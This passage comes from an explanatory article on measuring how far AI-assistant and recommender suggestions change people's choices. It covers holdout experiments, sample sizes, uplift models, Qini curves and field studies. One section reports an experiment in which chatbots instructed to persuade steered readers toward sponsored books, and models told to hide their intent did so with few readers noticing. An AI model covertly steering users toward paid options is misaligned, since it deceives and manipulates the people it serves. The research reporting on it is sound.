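| The city's most popular restaurant | 40% | 20 points | Suggesting the trattoria rather than the obvious choice |
| A neutral list of ten that includes the trattoria | 52% | 8 points | Singling out the trattoria when users already know it is an option |

Only the first row compares the suggestion with users' organic choices, so only that row separates prediction from causation. Some people book the trattoria because they learned of it from the suggestion. They would also learn of it from the neutral list in the last row, so the remaining 8 points come from the assistant's choosing it for them.

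Showing the other group a popular alternative makes the effect on the trattoria look larger, because the alternative draws customers away from it. When the measure is total activity, a better alternative usually makes the effect look smaller. This is why Zielnicki and colleagues estimated that Netflix's recommendations had a much smaller advantage over its 2015 algorithm than over random recommendations. A company that reports the effect of its suggestions should therefore say what it counted and what the other group got.

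The same issue affects ghost ads. If the shoe company stops advertising, some of its ad space goes to competitors, so people in the holdout see competitors' ads. Johnson and colleagues consider this the right baseline for an advertiser because it is what would happen if the company didn't advertise. Showing the holdout a charity's ad instead would hide the benefit of keeping competitors out. For a restaurant deciding whether to pay for suggestions, the equivalent baseline is whatever the assistant would suggest instead of that restaurant.

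The assistant can easily create a baseline by saying nothing when it would otherwise have suggested the trattoria unprompted. This is harder when Maria has asked where to eat. If the assistant refuses to answer, she may ask a different assistant and get the same suggestion, and the test would then underestimate the effect of suggestions in general. A neutral list in random order would still answer her question, but the test would no longer show what she would have done without any suggestion.

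### Using a language model's own randomness

A language model writes a reply piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from several likely ones, so two people who type the same request can get different suggestions. In *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) treat each such reply as a "micro experiment" on one person.

Take an invented log of 2,000 conversations about running watches, half of them with serious runners and half with casual ones.

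| | Replies that name a certain watch | Buy it if the reply names it | Buy it otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious runners | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| Casual runners | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Naming the watch raises purchases by 10 percentage points for both kinds of runner. But among all runners, 37% of those whose reply named the watch buy it, compared with 3% of the rest, a difference of 34 points. The difference is larger than the effect because the model mostly names the watch to serious runners, who are more likely to buy it anyway.

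To remove this bias, the analyst has the model generate a second, hidden reply to each request, then keeps only the conversations in which exactly one of the two replies names the watch. Both replies came from the same random process, so chance alone determined which one the runner saw. On average, this leaves 180 serious and 180 casual runners, and half of each group saw the reply that named the watch. Of the runners who saw that reply, 25% buy the watch, compared with 15% of the others, so the analyst gets the correct effect of 10 points without needing to know which runners were serious.

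The method discards 82% of the conversations in this example, and would discard more if the model nearly always named the same watch. It also requires the second reply to come from the same model version, with the same prompt and temperature (the setting that controls how random the replies are). Athey and colleagues note that model providers keep most old versions available, but not all.

The analyst can also check whether new replies match the originals by generating many for each request. Among requests where 70% of the new replies name the watch, about 70% of the replies that users originally saw should name it too. A large mismatch would mean that the new replies come from a different process than the originals. Instead of generating new replies, developers can use an alternative that the system considered at the time but didn't show, but they need to know how likely each option was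 to appear.

Replies that name the watch may differ from the others in other ways, such as length or enthusiasm, and the estimate includes the effects of those differences. The method also uses another reply the model could have given as the baseline. If every reply names some watch, the method can show whether the assistant moves buyers from one watch to another, but not whether they would have bought a watch without its help.

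### How many users a test needs

An experiment's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a yes-or-no choice, the approximate number of users needed in each of two equal groups is:

users per group = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the share of the holdout who make the choice, and p₁ is the share of users who make it after getting the suggestion. The 7.85 comes from the targets for power and false alarms. If a suggestion raises bookings from 45% to 46%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2475 + 0.2484) ÷ 0.0001, or about 39,000 users per group.

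| What the developer wants to detect | Total users needed |
|---|---|
| A 15-point effect, with half the users held out | 340 |
| A 1-point effect, with half held out | 78,000 |
| A 1-point effect, with 5% held out | 409,000 |
| A 1-point difference in effect between two halves of the users, with half of each held out | about 310,000 |

Companies often want small holdouts because each withheld suggestion could cost them a sale. Johnson and colleagues mention an advertiser that wanted to hold out less than 2% of users. Holding out 5% requires about five times as many users in total as an even split, but only about 20,000 of them go without suggestions, instead of 39,000. A company with millions of users may prefer the smaller holdout.

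The last row of the table matters for finding out whose choices the suggestions change, which means comparing the effect in one half of the users with the effect in the other. Each estimate uses only half the users, which doubles its variance. Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again, so the developer needs four times as many users to detect a difference between the halves as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

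Advertising experiments suggest that this precision is hard to reach. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) examined 25 experiments by large American retailers and financial companies, each with at least hundreds of thousands of people. In a typical retail campaign, ads that earned back their cost plus 25% would raise average spending by $0.35 per person. Average spending was about $7, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought little or nothing and a few spent a lot. Detecting a $0.35 increase with 80% power would take about 720,000 people in each group.

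Only 10 of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish ads that broke even from ads that had no effect, and only three could distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) report that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide.

Assistant developers can measure an effect more easily if they count a common choice, such as whether someone books a restaurant. A 1-percentage-point change in bookings is about four times as large, relative to natural variation, as the $0.35 change in spending. Total spending and rare purchases would be as hard for them to study as they are for advertisers. If 0.5% of users buy a certain watch without a suggestion, detecting a rise to 0.55% would take about 330,000 users in each group.

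Combining many experiments also helps. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2017), in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover*, analyzed 432 experiments on Google's ad network, averaging 4 million users each. The median campaign raised site visits by 17% and purchases or other target actions by 8%. An assistant developer could similarly combine tests of many suggestions, but the average result might not hold for the trattoria.

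## How far do suggestions move choices in controlled experiments?

Experiments with recommenders and assistants have found effects ranging from nothing detectable to a tripling of how often people choose an option. Researchers usually have to set up these experiments because ordinary conversations rarely show what the user did next. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, used an AI model to search 317 real conversations for ones about a purchase and found 67. The user wrote more about the purchase after the assistant's advice in only 18 of them, and the records don't show what anyone finally bought.

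### Recommending a film and merely mentioning it

A recommendation reminds someone that an option exists and gives them evidence that it would suit them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) separated these two effects on MovieLens, a noncommercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them.

For each of about 1,000 users, researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and grouped them into trios with nearly equal predictions. In each trio, they randomly assigned one film that the site could recommend, one that it could only mention, and one that it would neither recommend nor mention. To mention a film, the site showed its title and poster in a survey and asked how much the user expected to like it. Films in the recommendation group could appear in the same survey and among eight "top picks" on the home page,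 with a predicted rating and a link to more details.

Over about six months in 2021, users watched 1.2% of the films that the site left alone, about 1.4% of those it could mention and about 3.2% of those it could recommend. The films were grouped in trios with similar predicted ratings for the same user, so differences in taste can't explain the gap. Recommendations also increased the share of films whose details pages users opened, by 4.5 percentage points, while mentions had no effect on that share. Recommendations changed users' expectations of a film mainly when they had been unsure about it.

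Whether the effect of a mention looks small depends on how the researchers counted viewings. The figures above include a viewing only if there is some evidence that it was recent. If every new rating counts as a viewing, the three figures become 1.2%, 2.3% and 3.6%, and mentions account for almost half of the total effect. The survey probably prompted people to rate films they had seen years earlier, so the stricter count is more believable.

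It is less certain that the rest of the effect came from information. People see a film on the home page when they are looking for something to watch, which may make that exposure more effective than a poster in a survey. A later version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), still concludes that information matters more than exposure.

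### A chatbot with books to promote

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how an assistant affects choices when, unlike MovieLens, it has something to sell. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to each choose one from a catalog of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

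The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, at first without telling the participants. Suppose a reader asks the chatbot for a detective story set somewhere cold. The software finds the five closest matches and randomly picks one to be sponsored. The reader may strongly prefer one of the five, but that book has a one-in-five chance of being sponsored. If promotion had no effect, readers would therefore choose sponsored books 20% of the time, whatever their tastes.

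Ordinary advertising has no such baseline, because publishers might pay to promote books that already sell well. Readers might have chosen those books 40% of the time without any promotion. The lottery rules this out, so any reliable departure from 20% is an effect of how the page or chatbot presented the sponsored books.

| How readers chose | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | 95% interval |
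|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | Listed first | 22.4% | 18.3–26.5% |
| Chatbot | Shown first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 22.5–31.2% |
| Chatbot | Shown first, and the model had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 56.4–65.9% |
| Chatbot | As above, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 50.6–60.4% |

Placement alone had little effect. The share of readers who chose sponsored books from the search page was statistically indistinguishable from the 20% their own tastes would have produced, and the chatbot that showed sponsored books first did not differ significantly from the search page. Instructing the chatbot to persuade readers raised the share to 61.2%, 41 points above that baseline, so at least 41 of every 100 readers took a sponsored book in place of an unsponsored one. The five models did not differ significantly from one another.

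As with the trattoria and the bistro, comparing the promoted options directly with their rivals would exaggerate the effect of promotion. A sponsored book was about six times as likely to be chosen as an unsponsored one, but the promotion only tripled its chances.

The labels and the warning lowered the figure by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. With about 400 readers in each group, the true effect of the labels could be anything from zero to a reduction of about 12 points. The readers who saw labels took part in a second round a few weeks later, so readers were not randomly assigned to these two groups. The firmer finding is that more than half of the readers who saw labels still chose a sponsored book.

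Salvi and colleagues then offered every participant $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, because those who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the dollar more often. The similar rates could also mean that participants had little to gain or lose by switching books. Most didn't value any of the books at more than a dollar, and several books in a set may have suited a reader about equally well. The groups were also too small to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points.

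The researchers then told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, and offered the dollar again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had tried to persuade them, by 3.2 points where it had only shown sponsored books first, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. The 5-point fall represents about one in seven of those who had kept their book, so most of them stood by their choice. The explanation said the study was about manipulation by AI, which may itself have led some people to give up their book.

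Before that, only 22.3% of readers in the unlabeled persuasion group had reported any bias or steering. The researchers also scored how well participants could pick out the promoted books, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% in the unlabeled group and 35.1% among readers who had seen the warning and labels. Models instructed to hide their intent steered fewer readers than open persuasion did, but still far more than placement alone, and even fewer people noticed.

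The experiment shows how well current models can persuade when instructed to sell, under conditions that probably helped them. Participants made one choice in one session, spent none of their own money and had agreed not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a real shopper could read reviews. But Salvi and colleagues point out that a real advertiser would promote books to the readers most likely to want them, which could be more effective than promoting random books. Horta Ribeiro has a research grant from eBay for work on ethical shopping agents, but it did not fund this study.

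### Access to an assistant while shopping

In field experiments, shoppers spend their own money and can leave without buying anything. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven such experiments, which a large international shopping platform ran in 2023 and 2024. The one most similar to an assistant making suggestions involved 44,614 people who had sent the platform a question before buying. An AI chatbot answered two-thirds of them, and the rest got an automatic message that no customer service was available.

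About 7.3% of the chatbot group bought something, compared with 6.0% of the others. Average spending rose by 16.3% (95% interval roughly 5% to 28%) because more people bought something. Those who bought spent no more than before.

The baseline condition may have exaggerated this effect, because someone who asks a question and gets a refusal may leave in annoyance. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared the chatbot with human agents, and it did about as well. A chatbot that could pass customers on to a human raised spending by 25% compared with no service, but by only 11.5% compared with human agents alone, and the smaller increase was of borderline statistical significance.

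The platform did not share the conversations, so Fang and colleagues cannot tell how much of the effect came from useful answers and how much from persuasion. Someone who learns that a coat ships to Poland may buy it without any suggestion. In the other experiments, using AI to interpret search queries raised sales by 2.9%, and AI-written product descriptions raised them by 2.1%. AI-written push notifications and advertisement titles had no detectable effect on sales. One of the researchers worked for the platform and two others consulted for it.

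Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, studied an assistant that appeared as an icon during shopping livestreams, whether or not shoppers had asked for it. In these livestreams, presenters demonstrate products and viewers buy them on the spot. The assistant answered questions, recommended products and pointed out coupons in a private chat, and it waved when a viewer's public comment suggested they needed help. The University of Miami (2025) identifies the platform as Alibaba. The trial ran in February 2021, so the assistant was much less capable than current ones.

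For five days, the platform showed the icon to about half of its livestream shoppers, chosen by the last two digits of their account numbers. Wang and colleagues analyzed a random sample of 132,199 people. Those with access to the assistant placed 3.0% more orders, with an interval from almost zero to 6%. They also spent about 11% more, though this estimate is also imprecise. They did not click on more products or put more in their carts, so the assistant seems to have had more effect on the final decision to buy than on the search for products.

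The same data show that comparing users with non-users, as Amazon did with Rufus, would have been misleading. Shoppers who tapped the assistant's icon placed about 50% more orders than the group without access, and those who had access but never used the assistant placed about 8% fewer. This is probably because keen shoppers were more likely to use it.

Assistants that present products themselves have had less success. UBC's *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans… yet* (2025) describes a fashion retailer whose sales were barely higher with AI-generated presenters than with no presenter. That comparison used sales from before and after the presenters were introduced, rather than a randomized experiment.

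### Do fewer returns mean better matches?

Returns may help show whether the purchases people made with an assistant were good ones, though they can't show how many of those purchases the assistant caused. In the livestream trial, buyers without the assistant returned about 4.0% of their purchases, and buyers with it returned about 3.5%. Wang and colleagues report this as a 12.55% relative reduction, with an interval of roughly 3% to 22%. If the assistant had mostly led people to buy things they didn't want, returns should have gone up.

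The comparison covers only people who bought something, and the assistant affected who bought. If 1,000 orders without the assistant lead to 40 returns, and the assistant adds 30 orders from shoppers who keep everything, the return rate falls from 4.0% to 3.9%. Extra buyers alone therefore cannot explain a fall to 3.5%. Unless chance produced much of the difference, the assistant must also have changed what other people bought or made them more willing to keep it.

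Better matching between buyers and products is a plausible reason for the fall in returns. Livestream presenters move quickly and encourage impulse buying, so a viewer who can check a jacket's measurements may avoid ordering the wrong size. The fall was clear for new products, which had no reviews to consult, but not for other products. This fits the explanation, but the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also showed 150 people from Chinese universities a video of a livestream, with or without the assistant. Those who saw the assistant reported less uncertainty about the product (3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.4), but they were only imagining that they were shopping.

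The assistant could also have reduced returns without improving the match between shoppers and products. It told people about coupons, and a shopper may keep a mediocre jacket because it was cheap. Returning things is a nuisance, so some shoppers keep purchases they regret, and return rates don't capture mild disappointment. In the experiments Fang and colleagues report, the chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales much more than the livestream assistant did but had no detectable effect on returns.

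*How Do Product Recommendations Help Consumers Search?* provides more direct evidence by comparing the products themselves in a randomized field experiment with an ordinary recommender. It finds that recommendations led shoppers to products that were cheaper, closer to their tastes or both. However, it measured taste using the recommendation algorithm's own scores, so it partly assumes that those scores reflect what people like.

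### Why the effects differ

The table lists the main results. For the book experiment, the figure without promotion is the 20% that the lottery would produce.

| Experiment | What people got | What the researchers counted | Without it | With it | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | A chatbot with instructions to persuade | Readers who chose a sponsored book | 20% | 61.2% | 206% |
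| Salvi and colleagues | Sponsored books shown first in a chat | Readers who chose a sponsored book | 20% | 26.8% | 34% |
| Aridor and colleagues | Film recommendations | Films watched | 1.2% | 3.2% | 167% |
| Fang and colleagues | A chatbot in place of no service | Shoppers who bought something | 6.0% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | Access to a livestream assistant | Orders per 100 shoppers | About 92 | About 95 | 3% |

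Much of the variation comes from what the researchers counted. Everyone in the book experiment had to pick a book, so the chatbot only had to change which one. The two shopping experiments counted purchases, and shoppers could always buy nothing. The book experiment measured both kinds of outcome. Persuasion moved the choice between books by 41 points but had no detectable effect on whether readers preferred their book to a dollar.

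The averages also cover different people. Everyone in the chatbot trial had asked a question, whereas the livestream trial included shoppers who never used the assistant, so its 3% figure understates the effect on those who did. An experiment that varies access to an assistant also measures more than the effect of its suggestions. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), a study of the Chinese travel site Ctrip, found that people switch between the assistant and ordinary search, and warns that giving some of them access may also change how they search.

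In the book experiment, both groups saw the sponsored books first, so the difference between 26.8% and 61.2% came from what the chatbot wrote. Models instructed to persuade wrote more about the sponsored books and described the others less enthusiastically. Salvi and colleagues found that readers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had described the alternatives unenthusiastically, but the experiment did not randomize those descriptions.

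The experiment had no group in which the chatbot argued just as warmly for whichever book it judged the best match. It therefore can't separate the effect of a good argument from the effect of an instruction to sell, and its 61.2% is a poor guide to assistants without such an instruction. The shopping experiments can't separate the two either, because we can't tell how hard the retail chatbot pushed without the conversations.

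Suggestions have less effect on people who already know what they want. The participants in the book experiment came for a paid study, not for a particular book, and the books in each set all matched the same request, while many of the shoppers who wrote to the retail platform probably already had a product in mind. The MovieLens and livestream results are consistent with this. In MovieLens, recommendations changed expectations mainly for films people were unsure about, and the livestream assistant's clearest effects were on products without reviews.

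The low stakes probably also made the readers easier to sway. They lost nothing by choosing badly, and about two-thirds of them would have preferred a dollar to the book. Someone spending $800 on a laptop has more reason to check a chatbot's advice, but may also depend on it more if they know little about laptops. None of these experiments varied the stakes, and Salvi and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold for electronics or financial products.

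## Which users' choices change most?

The trattoria suggestion raised bookings from 45% to 60%, an average effect of 15 percentage points, but some users may have responded far more than others. To find out, the developer can predict how likely each user was to book without the suggestion, sort users into three equal groups by that prediction, and compare those who saw the suggestion with the holdout inside each group. Hypothetical results might look like this:

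| Predicted chance of booking unprompted | Holdout users who book | Users who book after the suggestion | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 35% | 25 points |
| Middle | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| High | 85% | 87% | 2 points |
| All users | 45% | 60% | 15 points |

In the low group, 35 of every 100 users book after seeing the suggestion and 10 of every 100 book without it, so the suggestion causes most of the bookings made after seeing it. The high group has the highest acceptance rate, but the suggestion adds the fewest bookings there. In that group, 87 of every 100 users book with the suggestion and 85 of every 100 book without it. Unless there are many sleeping dogs (users who book only if they don't see the suggestion), the assistant is mainly predicting what these users will do.

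The uplift for users with a set of recorded traits, x, is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

where E[… | x] means the average over all users with those traits. In the table, x is just the group a user belongs to. It could also include age, past bookings or the wording of a request. Because chance decided who saw the suggestion, τ(x) equals the booking rate among users with traits x who saw it, minus the rate among holdout users with the same traits.

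### Origins in direct marketing

Radcliffe and Surry became interested in this problem around 1996, while building marketing software. Companies were using "response models" to choose whom to mail. These models estimate how likely a customer is to buy after getting a mailing. A response model uses no data on customers who got no mailing, so it can't distinguish people the mailing would persuade from "sure things", who would buy anyway. Sure things are the easiest buyers to predict, and the company ends up spending much of its budget on them. If the mailing contains a coupon, the company also gives a discount to people who would have paid full price.

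Many of these companies already used control groups to measure whether a campaign had worked, but didn't use them to choose whom to target. In 1999, Radcliffe and Surry published a method for doing so, which they later called uplift modelling. Victor Lo, who worked in direct marketing at Fidelity Investments, published a different method in 2002, called "true lift".

US Bank got almost no extra sales from mailing the 30% of customers most likely to buy. Mailing a different 30%, chosen by an uplift model, produced 90% of the extra sales that the bank got from mailing everyone. A mobile phone company's campaign to keep customers had raised the share who left from 9% to 10%. When the company contacted only the 30% of customers that an uplift model chose, the share fell to under 8%. Radcliffe and Surry developed the software behind these results, so they had reason to pick their best cases.

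The method is still in commercial use. *LCM-Promo* (2026) describes an uplift model built from a language model. The delivery company iFood tested the uplift model on customers who had stopped ordering or seemed likely to. It raised conversions by 1% and cut promotion costs by 6% compared with iFood's earlier method.

### Estimating uplift from many traits

With three large groups, the developer can subtract one booking rate from another. With dozens of traits, each combination has too few users for a reliable comparison, so analysts use statistical models to pool information from similar users.

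The most obvious approach is to fit one model to the users who saw the suggestion and another to the holdout, then subtract the second model's prediction from the first's. For a user in the low group, the first model should predict 35% and the second 10%, an uplift of 25 percentage points.

Radcliffe and Surry found that subtracting one model's predictions from the other's rarely works well on real data. In a typical campaign, perhaps 1% of customers buy without a mailing and 1.1% buy with one. Each model is fitted to predict purchases, not the extra 0.1%, so it mostly picks up the traits that explain the 1%. They demonstrated this with 64,000 artificial records in which one trait strongly affected the outcome with or without the treatment, and a second trait weakly affected the uplift. Both models had the same structure, which reflected the first trait, and subtracting them missed the second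 trait's effect.

Lo instead fitted a single model to everyone. Whether a customer got the mailing was one of its inputs, and extra terms let the mailing's effect vary with each trait. The analyst then computes each person's predicted chance of buying with and without the mailing, and subtracts. *Meta-Learners for Estimation of Causal Effects* (2022) traces two standard methods of causal machine learning, the S-learner (one model) and the T-learner (two models), to this early marketing work. According to *Dirichlet-Tree Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026), the S-learner can overlook the treatment because it is only one input among many.

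A third approach replaces each user's outcome with a score whose average equals the uplift. Gutierrez and Gérardy (2016), in *Causal Inference and Uplift Modeling*, call this a transformed outcome. Let W be 1 for users who see the suggestion and 0 for the holdout, and let p be the probability of seeing it:

score = Y × W ÷ p − Y × (1 − W) ÷ (1 − p)

If half the users see the suggestion, a user who sees it and books scores 2, a holdout user who books scores −2, and everyone else scores 0. Suppose 35 of 100 low-group users who saw the suggestion booked, and 10 of 100 who didn't see it booked. The scores add up to 35 × 2 − 10 × 2 = 50, and dividing by 200 users gives 0.25, or 25 points. Any ordinary prediction method can then estimate the score from users' traits. But the scores are noisy, particularly with a small holdout. If only 5% of users are in the holdout, each booking there scores −20.

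The X-learner works better with small holdouts. It starts with the same two models as the T-learner, then uses each one to estimate the other group's missing outcomes. If Maria is in the low group and books after seeing the suggestion, and the holdout model predicts a 10% chance that she would have booked without it, her estimated effect is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. A similar user who saw the suggestion and didn't book gets 0 − 0.10 = −0.10. With 35 users of the first kind and 65 of the second, the average is again 0.25. For each holdout user, the analyst subtracts the actual outcome from the one predicted with the suggestion. The analyst then fits a model to each group's estimated effects and averages the two models. When the holdout is small, the average relies mostly on effects estimated using the model of users who saw the suggestion, because that model has more data.

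Analysts call these methods meta-learners because any prediction method can supply the models inside them. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (2017) compared several in simulations. The X-learner did well, but no method was best in every case.

Causal forests search directly for groups with different effects. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, applied one to an experiment with over 53,000 students at the City University of New York. A random selection of students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. The forest estimates each student's uplift in four steps:

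1. It draws 3,000 random samples of students.
2. Within each sample, it splits the students by traits such as age or grades, choosing each split to make the estimated effects on the two sides as different as possible. It keeps splitting until the groups reach a minimum size. The result is one tree.
3. For a given student, it weights all the others by how often they land in the same final group across the 3,000 trees.
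4. It takes the weighted renewal rate among students who got reminders and subtracts the weighted rate among those who didn't.

Within each tree, the forest uses different students' outcomes to choose the splits and to estimate the effects, a rule statisticians call honesty. Without it, a split that looked good by chance would also get an exaggerated effect estimate. Hadjipantelis, Chiang and Nagesh (2026), in *Significance-First Splitting*, note that Radcliffe and Surry's trees are good at finding subgroups but lack valid inference, so analysts can't rely on their margins of error.

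The reminders followed a different pattern from the trattoria table. They had the least effect on students who were least likely to renew without them and the most on those in the middle. This would be expected if the reminders multiplied everyone's odds of renewing by the same amount. Doubling the odds turns a 10% chance into 18%, a 40% chance into 57% and an 85% chance into 92%, so the middle group gains most. A suggestion may work differently from a reminder because it can introduce people to a restaurant they have never heard of. But a low organic choice rate doesn't prove that a suggestion had a large effect, so the developer has to measure the uplift in each group.

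### Testing estimates of an effect that nobody sees

A model may predict an uplift of 25 points for Maria, but nobody can observe the suggestion's true effect on her to check the prediction. Analysts can still test whether the model ranks users correctly. They take users whose data wasn't used to build the model, rank them by predicted uplift, and calculate how many extra bookings would come from making the suggestion only to those at the top. The table shows this calculation for 300 users from the trattoria example, 100 from each group.

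| Users who get the suggestion | Extra bookings, highest uplift first | Extra bookings, highest acceptance rate first | Extra bookings, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 2 | 15 |
| 200 | 43 | 20 | 30 |
| 300 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Plotting one of these columns gives a Qini curve, and the Qini score is the area between that curve and the line for random order. A model that ranks users by acceptance rate gets a negative score here because it does worse than picking users at random.

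According to *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?* (2026), a study of a program for monitoring blood pressure at home, the curve rises while the ranking passes through persuadables, stays flat for sure things and lost causes, and falls for sleeping dogs. But a flat stretch could also contain persuadables and sleeping dogs in equal numbers.

A Qini curve tests only whether a model ranks users in the right order. A model that predicted uplifts of 50, 36 and 4 points would rank the three groups correctly, and get a perfect curve, while doubling every effect. Analysts therefore also check calibration by sorting users into groups by predicted uplift and comparing each group's prediction with the measured difference between its treated and holdout members. But *Causal isotonic calibration for heterogeneous treatment effects* (2023) points out that a model can be well calibrated while predicting the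 same effect for everyone, in which case it can't identify who responds most.

Athey and colleagues ran this kind of check on the student data. They divided the students into ten groups and predicted the effects in each group with a forest built from the other nine. They then estimated a slope, which would be 1 if the predicted differences between students were the right size and 0 if they were noise. The slope was between 0.55 and 0.79 in different versions of the analysis, so the students did differ, but by less than the forest predicted. The predictions were still useful for ranking students. Athey and colleagues estimate that reminding only the half of students with the highest predicted effects would have achieved 68% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

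Sorting users by organic choice, as in the trattoria table, can also bias the results if the developer builds the prediction from the holdout's bookings and then measures uplift with the same holdout users. A holdout user who happened to book that night will tend to get a prediction that is too high and land in the high group, while one who happened to stay home will tend to land in the low group. Holdout bookings then look too rare in the low group and too common in the high group, so the suggestion will appear to affect the low group most even if it affects everyone equally. To avoid this, the developer can predict each holdout user's choice with a model built from other users.

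Two studies from 2026 suggest that analysts shouldn't rely on the Qini score alone. *UpliftBench* (Li, 2026) tested it on partly simulated data in which the true effects were known and the outcome was an amount rather than a yes-or-no choice. Given two models, the Qini score ranked the more accurate one higher 52% of the time, which is about chance. A related score that compares average outcomes did so 73% of the time. Li did not find this gap in two other families of data and could not explain the Qini score's failure.

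Yang, Liu and Huang (2026), in *Evaluating Uplift Modeling under Structural Biases*, simulated responses for 64,000 customers with real recorded traits, so they knew the true effects. They then added problems common in marketing data, including non-random targeting, customers who influenced each other, and errors and gaps in the recorded traits. They ranked nine models by how well each chose the best 30% of customers to target. Rankings by the score based on averages had correlations of 0.78 to 0.95 with the true ranking, compared with 0.23 to 0.75 for the Qini score. They think this is because the Qini calculation scales up the control group's results to match the treated group, which magnifies errors when the control group is small. Companies usually want small control groups, so this could matter for assistants.

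Even data from a randomized experiment may not be fully random. *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes data from the ride-hailing company DiDi, where only about 0.65% of traffic was in the randomized data. Budget limits, promotions in particular cities and software errors also influenced who got which discount, so the groups differed in more than their discounts. A developer should compare the traits of the holdout with those of other users before estimating anything.

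### What an auditor would ask

Marketers look for persuadables so they can reach them, but someone auditing an assistant wants to know who these users are and what the suggestions move them towards.

Suppose that without the suggestion, 10 of every 100 users in the low group book the trattoria, 30 book a noodle bar and 60 stay home. With it, 35 book the trattoria, 14 book the noodle bar and 51 stay home. Of the trattoria's 25 extra bookings, 16 correspond to bookings the noodle bar lost and nine to people who would have stayed home. The trattoria's marketer would value all 25 equally. An auditor would want to know whether the trattoria pays the assistant's developer, whether it costs more than the noodle bar, and whether the people in the low group are newcomers to the city who wanted ideas or people on tight budgets.

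Online marketplaces face a version of this problem, since a promotion can raise one seller's sales at the expense of another's. *CanniUplift* (2026) describes an uplift model that corrects for such losses. In a test lasting about a week in October 2025, the model increased the extra sales from promotions across the whole platform by 4.08%, and marketing costs fell by 2.45%.

Auditors also need to know the size of each effect, whereas a marketer with a fixed budget may need only to rank people by effect. Li tested scores that use only the ranking on data from a job-training experiment, where the task was to decide which people the training would help at all. Choosing a model by its Qini score, or by other scores of this kind, did no better than choosing one at random.

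An auditor has to account for whether the developer uses an uplift model to decide who gets suggestions. Suppose the assistant starts suggesting the trattoria only to the low group. The acceptance rate falls from 60% to 35%, which makes the assistant look like a worse predictor, while the average effect on the people who get the suggestion rises from 15 to 25 points. Both numbers change because the assistant has stopped making the suggestion to people who would have gone anyway, not because any user has become easier to influence.

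### Recommenders that skip sure things

Spotify has tested a recommender of this kind on its app's home page. Its existing model predicted how likely a user was to play an album or podcast after seeing it recommended. Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* that such a model favors devoted fans, who check for an artist's new releases every week anyway. Spotify was already withholding a small share of recommendations at random, so the researchers used records of those cases to add a second prediction.

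The new model has a shared part, which processes information about the user and the content, and two outputs, or "heads". One head estimates p₁, the chance that the user plays the content after seeing the recommendation. The other estimates p₀, the chance that the user plays it without seeing the recommendation. The first head is trained on recommendations that users saw, the second on recommendations that were withheld, and the shared part on both.

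Normally, p₁ − p₀ would be the uplift. At Spotify the subtraction is invalid because the two heads cover different periods. Spotify counts plays for minutes to hours after showing a recommendation, but for two days after withholding one, since people take longer to find things on their own. With or without a recommendation, a fan might be certain to play an album within two days and have a 40% chance of playing it in the first few hours. For this fan, p₁ is 40% and p₀ is 100%, so the subtraction gives −60 points even though the recommendation has no effect. The two sets of records also come from different points in the system, and the recommendations that Spotify's servers send differ by about 30% from those that appear on users' screens.

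Vlontzos and colleagues therefore have the app show a recommendation only if p₁ is above one threshold and p₀ is below another. The second condition excludes people who will probably find the content themselves. These conditions don't always select the users with the highest uplift. If the threshold for p₀ is 40%, a user whose chance of playing an album would rise from 45% to 80% gets no recommendation, while one whose chance would rise from 35% to 36% may get one.

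They tested the rule for two weeks on millions of users, comparing the new model with both thresholds against the same model with only the first. The second threshold cut the number of recommendations shown by 7.1% (95% interval 6.9% to 7.2%). Time spent on recommended content fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant (interval from a 0.86% fall to a 0.21% rise). Training on both kinds of records also helped the new model predict p₁ more accurately than the old one.

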